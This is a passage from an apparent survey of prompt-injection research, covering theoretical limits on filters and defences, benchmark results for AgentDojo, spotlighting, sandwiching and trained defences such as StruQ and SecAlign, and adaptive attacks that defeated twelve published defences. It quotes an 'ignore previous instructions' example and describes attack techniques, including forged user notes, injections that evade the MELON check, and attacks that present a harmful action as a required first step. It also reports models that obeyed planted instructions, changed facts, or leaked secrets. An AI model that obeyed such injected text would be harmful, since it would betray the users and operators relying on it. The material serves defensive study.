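Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10, values within or close to the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Llama models. Each typical sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e^10, or about 22,000. Two sentences bring those odds to about 1 to 2, and a third makes P₋ about 11,000 times as likely as P₊. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives 2.7 sentences. Further training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence to that number.

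A second theorem shows that when a protective prompt precedes the conversation, the length of text that guarantees misbehaviour grows roughly in proportion to the length of that prompt. With the values the researchers measured for one behaviour in Llama 2 13B, a protective prompt of 20 sentences adds about 36 sentences to the length that gives a 90% guarantee. A shorter text may also work, because the theorem gives a length that is sufficient but may not be the minimum. In the researchers' experiment, the model's default protective prompt delayed misbehaviour by about one sentence.

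The theorems make strong assumptions. The bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one as the text grows. The second theorem also assumes a limit on how much the two components differ. Nobody can extract these components from a real model, so a model fine-tuned to misbehave stood in for P₋ in the experiments. A model that became more resistant to hostile text as it accumulated would not fit the mixture. The theorems concern bad behaviour in general, so applying them to prompt injection requires assuming that one of the components obeys instructions found in data.

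### What filters can and cannot decide

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and check its inputs or outputs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem to show why a filter cannot always judge text by its meaning. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Prompts can contain programs, so no filter can correctly judge every possible prompt by what the program in it would do. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it does not rule out a perfect filter for inputs of limited length.

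Their result on outputs does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the recipient can decode it. For any harmless-looking output, some cipher would turn a forbidden text into exactly that output, and the filter has no information about which ciphers the recipient can reverse. A filter guaranteed to stop forbidden content would therefore have to block every output.

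Real models make mistakes with complicated ciphers, although access to a tool that runs code makes the assumption more realistic. The result applies well to data theft, because the attacker can choose both the encoding and the recipient. It matters less if the application accepts only a short list of approved outputs. If software rejected everything from the recruiter's assistant except a whole number from 0 to 10, a hidden instruction could hardly make the assistant leak another candidate's CV, but it could still change a 3 to a 9.

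*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model sees them cannot have all three of these properties: similar prompts produce similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every result is safe. The proof, which was checked by computer in the language Lean, treats prompts as points in a connected space and gives each a danger score. Only prompts scoring below a threshold are safe, and some of them lie arbitrarily close to prompts exactly on the threshold. A filter with the first two properties must also leave some of those threshold prompts unchanged, so not every result is safe.

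A prompt exactly on the threshold may not be a working attack. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive, Bhatt and colleagues assume that the danger score rises faster in some direction than the filter can reduce it. The proof rules out one kind of perfect filter, and many products use other kinds. It does not apply to filters that reject suspicious prompts outright, to checks on outputs, or to changes in the model's training or design.

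### A proof that instructions and data are inseparable

Pant and colleagues try to show more generally that no defence working entirely inside an ordinary model can guarantee that it will stop every injection. Their argument has three premises: untrusted text enters the calculation that controls the model's actions, the model can identify who wrote a text only from representations that trusted and untrusted text share, and training covers a limited number of the countless ways to express the same content.

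For the second premise they use a standard formula. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart is

½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two produce identical distributions of internal representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The error is above zero whenever there is any overlap. It can still be very small: a TV of 0.999 gives an error of 0.05%. Pant and colleagues prove that the embeddings of single tokens overlap, since both kinds of text use many of the same words. For the later layers, which have access to context, they assume it.

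The theorem's security property, "Semantic-Faithful Control", is also a poor match for prompt injection. It requires that untrusted texts with the same meaning always have the same effect on refusals, tool calls and other controlled actions. A model could meet this requirement by obeying every injected command, however the attacker encoded it. Even a model that refused every attack would violate it if an odd spelling changed the probability of refusal by a millionth.

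The last step of the proof also goes too far. Pant and colleagues rightly say that correct behaviour on a finite set of training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on a new one. They then conclude that the model must fail on some new example, but a model may generalise correctly to inputs it has never seen. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that training on examples cannot by itself certify a model against every possible attack. Elsewhere they describe their result in similar terms and say that imperfect defences remain worthwhile.

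### Building the distinction into the model

Pant and colleagues exclude models that separate trusted from untrusted text by design, and name ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged, but splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. The application marks which tokens are data, so an attacker cannot change their status by typing a label. The developers then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples so that it learns to use the difference in embeddings.

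In tests on six models, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over standard versions that marked the data with labels and a prompt. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one collection of indirect injections, and from 45% to 36% on another. Giving the injected text instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings made the model follow it almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provided protection.

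ASIDE is therefore good evidence against the claim that models can never have a reliable internal marker for data. Attacks still succeed because the marker doesn't force the model to treat the marked text as data. The rotated text enters the same attention calculation, and the model still has to learn how to respond to it. The tests also covered only single exchanges in which the role of each passage was clear in advance, whereas an agent may have to treat a document as data until the user asks it to follow the document's steps.

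Other work, such as *DRIP* (Liu, Lin and Dong, 2025), combines design changes with training aimed directly at the problem. Training can clearly improve separation, and the theory sets no ceiling on the average score, but a higher average does not show how hard attacks are to find.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop attacks that use false statements instead of instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent ignores all such statements, it will reject genuine approvals too.

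This trade-off is provably unavoidable when the agent cannot tell two situations apart. Suppose the approval is genuine in one situation and forged in the other, and the agent has exactly the same information in both. It must then pay with the same probability q in both. It pays the fraudster with probability q and refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The proof does not show that such a pair of situations exists in a given system. If the agent can look up approvals in a record that outsiders cannot alter, it can tell these two situations apart.

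Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count such deception as prompt injection, while narrower definitions require an instruction. The definition affects how much separating instructions from data more effectively could help. In the researchers' tests, two of Meta's prompt injection detectors performed close to chance at distinguishing emails that claimed authority from otherwise identical emails that did not. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

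### The comparison with people

People also receive instructions and information through the same channel. A clerk reads both the manager's notes and the fraudster's letters, and forged invoices sometimes get paid. Companies employ clerks without proof that they will never be fooled, but limit what each one can approve and ask for a second signature on large payments. This suggests that language models can also be usable without such a proof.

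A company that warns its clerks about fraud would still not give each of them unlimited access to its bank account, so the comparison with clerks gives little reason to rely on instructions alone. Models also differ from clerks in ways that help attackers. A model that starts each task afresh has no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a clerk who received forty strange letters from the same person would become suspicious. Thousands of companies may also use the same model, so an attacker can develop an attack on one copy and use it against another.

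Some of these differences can shrink. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested three models as assistants to a user who had delegated a limited set of tasks. With no earlier requests to compare against, the models carried out between 30% and 36% of requests that went beyond the delegation. After the models had seen legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7% for one and about 24% for the other two. Seeing normal requests made unusual ones easier to recognise, as it does for a new employee. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who can shape the early history could use it to make later requests seem normal.

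### "No guarantee" and "always fails"

A guarantee of security would mean that no attack has any chance of succeeding, whatever the attacker's budget of time, money and attempts. Saying that a defence "always fails" would mean that some attack is almost certain to succeed even on a small budget. The formal results give reasons to doubt that prompts or ordinary training can provide the guarantee, but they do not show that every system is easy to attack. Pant and colleagues themselves tried five kinds of attack on two small open models, and both models refused the harmful request every time.

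Most real systems probably lie in between, where the cost of an attack matters. Suppose an attacker can subvert one assistant in ten minutes but must spend £100,000 to subvert another. Neither is guaranteed to resist attack, but if the most an attacker could gain from either is £1,000, the second may be secure enough for its purpose. That judgement changes if the same attack text works against 500 other companies, because the attacker pays to develop it only once.

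Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which data written into a computer's memory ends up running as code. No single measure stopped buffer overflows. Over about three decades, engineers added a series of imperfect protections. Attackers found ways around several, but together the protections made attacks much harder. Programming languages that prevent the error altogether came into wide use later, and programs written in them are still replacing older code.

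## Experiments with fixed attacks: how far defensive wording and training reduce success

Researchers have to measure how often an attack works against a particular system because they cannot predict it from theory. In the simplest experiments, they write the attacks in advance, run them against a model with and without a defence, and compare the results.

### How a test works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test of this kind. It gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office suite with mail and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases:

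40 × 6 (office) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (bank) = 629

In each case, the software plants the attacker's instruction in data that the agent must read to do the user's task. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too.

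The test measures how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. The success rate here is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Task completion matters because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. A test of the recruiter's assistant could pair the request to score new applications with a hidden line asking for the other CVs, then check the outbox and the scores.

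The main attack was a forged note, supposedly from the user, asking the agent to do another job first. These are some of the 2024 results, with no added defence:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 29% | 26% |
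| Command R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |

Command R+ failed at most tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often can't carry out the attacker's task even when they try. Its apparent security therefore doesn't show that it resists attacks. Claude 3 Opus is a better example, because it was about as capable as GPT-4o and the attack succeeded against it far less often.

These figures are out of date because frontier models have since saturated AgentDojo. Its standard attack now works so rarely on them that the scores are barely informative. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. In the trials of *Render Before Reading* (2026), it never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. Some of that resistance came from inaction, since the model often put off financial actions when the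 request lacked detail. To test it properly, the researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) found that results on AgentDojo varied substantially among 13 models. AgentDojo has also grown, and *SecOPD* (2026) used a version with 949 cases, so old and new scores are not strictly comparable.

Planted instructions can still work even when a test is saturated. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as enterprise agents in 147 new attack scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, which sells AI security and benefits from alarming results, but the contrast with AgentDojo is large enough to suggest that resistance to one well-known attack is weak evidence of resistance to others.

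### Warnings and examples in the system prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence telling the model not to obey instructions in the document. At Microsoft, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this and several stronger measures in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation on one attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. The models had to summarise the documents or answer questions about them. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole response, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword was a failed attack.

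Without a defence, the attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded in roughly 50% to 60% of documents, and adding a warning made almost no difference. The warning helped more on text-davinci-003, an older model, but the attack's success rate stayed high.

Adding worked examples to the warning seemed to work much better, with attack success on GPT-3.5-Turbo falling below 5%. Hines and colleagues showed the model an ordinary passage with a proper summary, then an injected instruction with a response that described it instead of obeying it. They distrusted the result because their examples resembled the attacks in the test. A model that has just seen how to handle one "ignore previous instructions" message should do well on a thousand variations of it, so the result is weak evidence about how it would handle an attack that looks different.

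Newer models vary in how well they follow defensive rules in a prompt. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), agents using two open-weight models were told not to follow any instructions in tool outputs. The standard AgentDojo attack still succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Gemma-4 and 26% against gpt-oss. A company that changes models can therefore lose much of a rule's protection even if the rule stays the same.

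### Delimiters and repeated instructions

Delimiters are symbols that mark where untrusted text begins and ends. The system prompt names the symbols and tells the model not to obey anything between them. In tests by Hines and colleagues, delimiters cut attack success on GPT-3.5-Turbo by about half. The researchers still advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can copy them into the document. On AgentDojo, delimiters raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 50% to 56%.

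Another measure, which developers call sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the untrusted text sits between two copies of the legitimate instruction. It reduced the forged note's success rate against GPT-4o from 48% to 28%. The agent also completed more tasks when no attack was present, 86% compared with 69%, probably because the repetition helped it follow the request.

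The position of the repeated request may explain part of the protection. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with success rates of up to 70%, and sandwiching puts the user's request after them. They doubted that the defence would work against an attacker who expected it, since the attacker could inject an instruction to ignore the next request. But sandwiching takes little effort, and researchers still use it, as in the AgentDojo tests in *SecOPD*.

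### Spotlighting

Delimiters mark only the edges of a document. Hines and colleagues proposed marking all of the text, so that every part shows where it came from. They call the family of techniques spotlighting, which includes delimiters as its weakest form. In datamarking, software replaces the spaces in the document with a special character. In encoding, it converts the document into another notation, such as base64, which capable models can read. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text.

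Suppose the recruiter's assistant receives a CV whose last line contains an ordinary phrase followed by the start of a hidden instruction. The line would reach the model in one of these forms:

```
No defence:   References on request. Ignore previous instructions
Delimiters:   <<References on request. Ignore previous instructions>>
Datamarking:  References^on^request.^Ignore^previous^instructions
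Encoding:     UmVmZXJlbmNlcyBvbiByZXF1ZXN0LiBJZ25vcmUgcHJldmlvdXMgaW5zdHJ1Y3Rpb25z
```

The model can still read the instruction, but the instruction now looks like the rest of the CV rather than like the company's rules.

The researchers report that spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%. With encoding, the success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo was 0.0% when the model summarised documents and 1.8% when it answered questions. With datamarking, the rates on the same tasks were 3.1% and 8.0%, both above the reported 2%. Datamarking did better on other models, with 1.0% on GPT-4 for questions and 0.0% on text-davinci-003 for both tasks.

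GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread encoded text and became much worse at ordinary language tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. GPT-4 handled encoding well on most tasks. Datamarking did not measurably reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four standard tests, so the practical option for that model was datamarking, with an attack success rate of 3% to 8%. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, none used tools, and the attacks were all variations of one basic type.

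The researchers also considered an attacker who has a copy of the system prompt and can imitate the marker if it is always "^". Software can instead pick a new random marker for every request. There are N^k possible markers of k characters drawn from a set of N, so five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million. If the software inserts the marker at random points in the text, the attacker also can't avoid it by writing without spaces.

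Random markers make the boundary hard to forge, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text. Hines and colleagues compare the problem to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the conversation. Engineers chose frequencies that speech rarely reached, which prevented callers from triggering the tones by accident, but hobbyists learned to play them and make free calls. Microsoft (2025) uses spotlighting and hardened system prompts as part of a defence that also includes detection tools.

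### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Model-level defences train the model further instead of changing the prompt. A typical training example is an ordinary task with an extra instruction planted in the data. For the recruiter's assistant, the input might be a CV with a hidden instruction, and the target answer would be the score the CV deserves without it. Training on many such examples makes the model less likely to obey instructions that appear in the data.

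The best-known methods build on this idea in different ways:

- The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, trains a model to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits the higher-ranked ones and to ignore it when they conflict. The researchers reported that GPT-3.5 became much more resistant, even to kinds of attack missing from its training, with little loss of ability.
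- StruQ, also from 2024, divides the input into just two parts, an instruction and data. Software formats the input with reserved markers, and the model trains on examples that include instructions in the data part, which it must ignore. Its developers reported a large gain in resistance and little or no loss of quality.
- SecAlign trains on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input. One answer follows the user, the other follows the injected instruction, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.
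- Meta SecAlign applies the same method to Llama models that anyone can download. Its developers reported that training on general examples also protected agents that use tools.

SecAlign had the most striking reported result. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) summarises it as a fall in injection success to about 0% with no loss of usefulness. Attackers who later adapted to these defences succeeded far more often against several of them, including some that relied on training.

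The training examples limit what the model learns. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know Thy Enemy* that earlier training sets included too few kinds of injected instruction and put them in too few places. Their method, InstruCoT, uses GPT-4.1 to write instructions that conflict with a given system prompt to different degrees. For the recruiter's assistant, a mild conflict might be a request to rank candidates by age, and an extreme one a request for a poem about the sea. Software then places the instructions in the user's message, the data, both, or an otherwise empty input.

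InstruCoT also trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model lists every instruction in the input, writes whether each conflicts with the system prompt and why, and then decides which to follow. In tests with seven known attack methods, four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters trained this way resisted an average of 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful content.

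This approach evaluates an instruction's content as well as its location, which helps when an attack arrives in the user's own message. It should be weaker against requests that fit the system prompt. For example, inviting candidates to interview is part of a recruiter's assistant's job, so an instruction in a CV to invite the candidate doesn't obviously conflict with the system prompt.

Training can also damage a model in unexpected ways. The paper on SecOPD, another trained defence, examines 46 maths problems that the original model solved and the defended one got wrong. Only four errors were mistakes in reasoning. In 20 cases, the final answer switched to an unrelated problem. A company that checks only whether attacks succeed would miss this kind of fault.

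### Extracting the system prompt

Training can also make a model less likely to reveal its instructions. The InstruCoT data included three types of privacy attack: requests for the system prompt, for personal details and for confidential business information. After training, the four models tested by Chang and colleagues resisted an average of 98.0% of privacy attacks. This average covers all three types, so the rate for system prompts alone could be higher or lower.

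Even a 2% success rate is a concern when the prompt contains a secret that never changes. Every conversation with the recruiter's assistant begins with the same system prompt, so an attacker who fails can try again in a new conversation, and one leak is enough. Asking the model not to reveal its instructions may deter a curious user, but Hines and colleagues tell designers to assume that an attacker already has the entire prompt. Random markers are useful under that assumption because they change with each request, whereas a password in the prompt still works after it leaks.

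### Generated compliance documents

In most of these tests, the attacks had simple goals, such as producing a keyword or a bank transfer. Some researchers have since tested attacks on business documents, where an attack may succeed by causing a single wrong number.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn source material into industrial paperwork, including chemical hazard summaries, customs classifications, inspection reports and structured records of suppliers' quotes. The researchers planted instructions to override the task, leave something out, change a fact, break the required format or leak information. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded.

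That average depends heavily on the choice of models. Three were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and attacks on them succeeded 84% to 90% of the time. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet. The researchers tested no defences, so the experiment doesn't show what better prompts could achieve.

The type of attack mattered almost as much. Claude Sonnet never obeyed an instruction to override its task, but attacks that changed a fact succeeded against it 45% of the time and against GPT-4o every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that an instruction to change a fact looks like the corrections users make all the time. The model only has to use a different value, not break a rule.

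The researchers scored attacks by searching the output for text that would indicate success, which could overstate some rates. When processing one supplier's quote, Claude Sonnet kept the correct price of $11,040 and noted that it had ignored an instruction to change it to $0.01. A search for the false price might count that warning as a successful attack. In another case, the model warned about a suspicious confidential section in a supplier's document but leaked the secret reference number by quoting it in the warning.

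### False statements in evidence and code

A model can still treat false statements as true when the text containing them is marked as data. Few tests isolate this effect, because most planted texts contain both a false claim and an instruction.

This problem is acute for criminal investigators who use language models to search seized computers, because the suspect may have written most of what the model reads. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image with a note written to look like the output of an image classifier. The note labelled the animals as triceratops and included an instruction to disregard the earlier label. When asked whether the case contained any pictures of rhinos, a small Gemma model answered no and cited the note as its reason.

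The model could not check the note against the photographs because the forensic software passed it only text. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. This fix did not work for the other model they tried. In a separate experiment, a note contained an instruction to contact an outside web address, which could warn the suspect. The model considered that the instruction might be an attack but followed it anyway.

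These were single demonstrations, so they don't measure success rates. The attacks often failed because the model never opened the note, and they worked less often on larger models. The demonstrations show that false evidence can work, and that a model's suspicion does not always stop it from acting.

Thornton ran a much larger test on code review and found that misleading comments had almost no effect on whether models caught security flaws. The test used 100 pieces of code, each with one known flaw, and added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Some comments also told the reviewer not to report the flaw. Across eight models, the change in the share of flaws found ranged from −5% to +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On a subset of 30 samples, invented approval records and false technical arguments that cited real standards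 were no more effective.

This is good evidence against a large effect from comments of this kind, but it does not rule out a small one. If a comment made a model miss five flaws out of 100 that it had otherwise found, and helped it find no new ones, the exact test would give p = 2 × 0.5^5 = 0.0625. That is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, even though an attacker would benefit from the five misses.

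Other studies of code review found larger effects. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested whether misleading text in scripts could change a model's verdict. Mitchell's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that the company made 18,400 calls to seven models using 100 malicious or abusive scripts, and found that comments could lead models to judge the scripts harmless. In a study by Shahriar and colleagues, described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), all eight models responded to cues such as a note that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe. The cues mainly changed how willing the models were to report any flaw, and had less effect on their ability to tell safe code from unsafe code.

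The disagreement comes partly from how much effort the attackers made. Thornton never revised the comments, whereas *ALIBI* (2026) and *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) tested their false claims on the reviewing system, refined them, and deceived it far more often. Crude claims can even make a reviewer suspicious.

An injection's success probably also depends on the task. An AI code reviewer can check a comment against the code. Thornton contrasts this with AI reviews of scientific papers, where quality is partly a matter of opinion and simple planted instructions have been very effective. Screening a CV is more like reviewing a paper, because the recruiter's assistant has little to check the claims against.

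Telling the model to be sceptical also works less well than changing its input. According to *Trusting the Tool*, the ALIBI researchers found that separating code from its comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. However, Thornton found that removing comments made weaker models miss more flaws, because honest comments had been helping them. Giving the models the findings of a conventional code scanner worked best, raising detection to 96.9%.

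### Copied attacks and new wording

Tests with fixed attacks are realistic for one common kind of attacker, the person who copies a phrase from the internet. If 50 applicants paste the same line into their CVs, a defence that cuts the line's success rate from 50% to 2% reduces the expected number of successes from 25 to 1. A few lines of prompt or a different model may be enough to achieve that reduction.

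The benefit may disappear when the attack's wording changes. Against undefended GPT-4o, AgentDojo's forged note succeeded about half as often when it addressed the model as Claude. Choosing the best of four existing attacks in each case raised the success rate from 48% to 58%. The plain "ignore previous instructions" version succeeded only 5% of the time. A company that tested GPT-4o with that phrase alone would have thought it fairly safe, even though an attacker using the forged note would have succeeded almost nine times as often.

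## Experiments with attackers who adapt to published defences

Once researchers publish a defence, an attacker can read how it works, try an attack, look at the result and try again. A test that allows this comes closer than a fixed test to measuring how the defence performs against the best available attack.

Researchers earlier proposed many ways to protect image classifiers from subtly altered pictures, and others broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that language models are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago. Developers usually reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, adjusted their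 attacks to eight defences for agents and succeeded more than half the time against each.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive" in this research. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker refines the attack over repeated attempts, perhaps without knowing what the defence is. The most demanding tests use attackers who do both.

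### How the search works

In most adaptive attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to propose more.

Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which token changes would make the desired output more likely. It requires a copy of the model's weights, and the resulting text often looks like gibberish. In reinforcement learning, the attacker trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that work. In model-guided search, the attacker doesn't train the second model, but shows it earlier attempts with their results and asks for better ones. Human testers also use the results of earlier attempts to improve their attacks, but do so by hand.

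Gradient search has access to the most information, yet it is often the weakest method. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, replaced the gradient-guided choice of tokens in a standard attack with a random one and found almost no difference on average. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found the same in attacks on agents.

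Automatic scoring can also mislead a search. An attack model that Nasr and colleagues trained against StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such tricks.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences with the methods they thought most likely to work on each. They allowed up to 800 queries per scenario for model-guided search, and 160 attempts per example (32 sessions of five) for reinforcement learning. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

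| Kind of defence | Defence | Attacker's goal | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spotlighting | Unauthorised action by an agent | 99% |
| Prompt | Sandwiching | Unauthorised action by an agent | 95% |
| Prompt | RPO, a protective text tuned by computer | Harmful content | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Harmful content | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | A chosen phrase in the output | 100% |
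| Training | Meta SecAlign | Unauthorised action by an agent | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | Unauthorised action by an agent | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | Unauthorised action by an agent | 94% |
| Detector | PIGuard | Unauthorised action by an agent | 71% |
| Detector | Model Armor | Unauthorised action by an agent | 90% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | A different task from the one assigned | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
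| Hidden check | MELON | Unauthorised action by an agent | 95% |

The rates for spotlighting, sandwiching and the detectors are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agent tests used 80 AgentDojo scenarios and counted a scenario as broken if any one of up to 800 attempts made the agent carry out the attacker's action, whether or not it also finished the user's task. A rate of 99% therefore means that the search found at least one working text in nearly every scenario, though most of the texts it tried may have failed. Nasr and colleagues consider a defence broken if any of the four methods defeats it, which is a reasonable standard for testing a claim of near-zero risk. However, the rates do not predict how often an ordinary attack would succeed. The goals also differ between tests, so readers cannot use the table to rank the defences.

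The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent repeats a tool call, since the call must then have come from the untrusted text. The search had a 76% success rate without a description of MELON. When the researchers added one, the search soon found texts that told the agent to take the harmful action only during the real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

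Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content. In most of their scenarios, injected text could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. The 12 results are therefore not evidence against these defences.

### What prompt-level defences added

The same experiment gives separate results for spotlighting and sandwiching on four models. In this table, the fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard forged note, and the adaptive attack is model-guided search.

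| Model | No defence: fixed / adaptive | Spotlighting: fixed / adaptive | Sandwiching: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

On the first three models, neither defence made a real difference to the adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-level defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. Their results for GPT-5 Mini fit that conclusion less well, because spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate by 28 percentage points. Some of the drop could be chance, since the search's results vary a good deal from run to run and each scenario was run only once. The researchers expect that a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not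 test this.

The number of queries before the first success shows whether the prompts at least made working attacks harder to find. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 without a defence and 14 with either spotlighting or sandwiching. On GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defence, 73.5 with spotlighting and 38 with sandwiching. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate the total effort against GPT-5 Mini.

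One successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because it gives the agent another reason to take the supposed first step. Similarly, a second reminder to score the applications would not protect the recruiter's assistant from a CV that describes a harmful action as part of the scoring procedure.

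### Human testers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios in a web page, watched the agent's tool calls and revised their injections. They beat all 40 challenges and produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

Human contestants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The contestants together broke all 29, and the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, whereas the search had one run. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

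The success rate per submission was far lower. In the sandwiching challenge, it was 0.2% to 0.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 3% to 12% for the other models. Spotlighting seemed to make some models more vulnerable. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with the defence, compared with 28.8% without it. Against Grok 4, the rate fell from 10.9% without spotlighting to 2.7% with it. The contest tested each defence in only one scenario, and contestants varied in skill and persistence, so these differences are weak evidence of the defences' effects.

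### StruQ and SecAlign under stronger attack

Training worked much better than prompts in tests with fixed attacks, so the adaptive results for StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that rely on training, matter more. Their developers had already tested them against some optimised attacks. *StruQ* (2024) reported that its training cut the success rate of a model-guided search against a Llama model from 97% to 9%, but that of a gradient attack only from 97% to 58%. *SecAlign* (2024) reported success rates under optimised attack that were less than a quarter of StruQ's.

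In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out that the developers had tested their defences mainly against one injected instruction, which told the model to print a single word. The researchers repeated the tests with a range of injected tasks, such as detecting spam or answering multiple-choice questions. They measured the attack success value, which is the model's average performance on the attacker's task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

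| Llama 3 8B version | Handwritten attack | Gradient attack | Gradient attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The two numbers in each cell come from a set of seven language tasks and a set of multiple-choice questions. The gradient attacks covered only 50 and 25 cases, because they need a lot of computing power.

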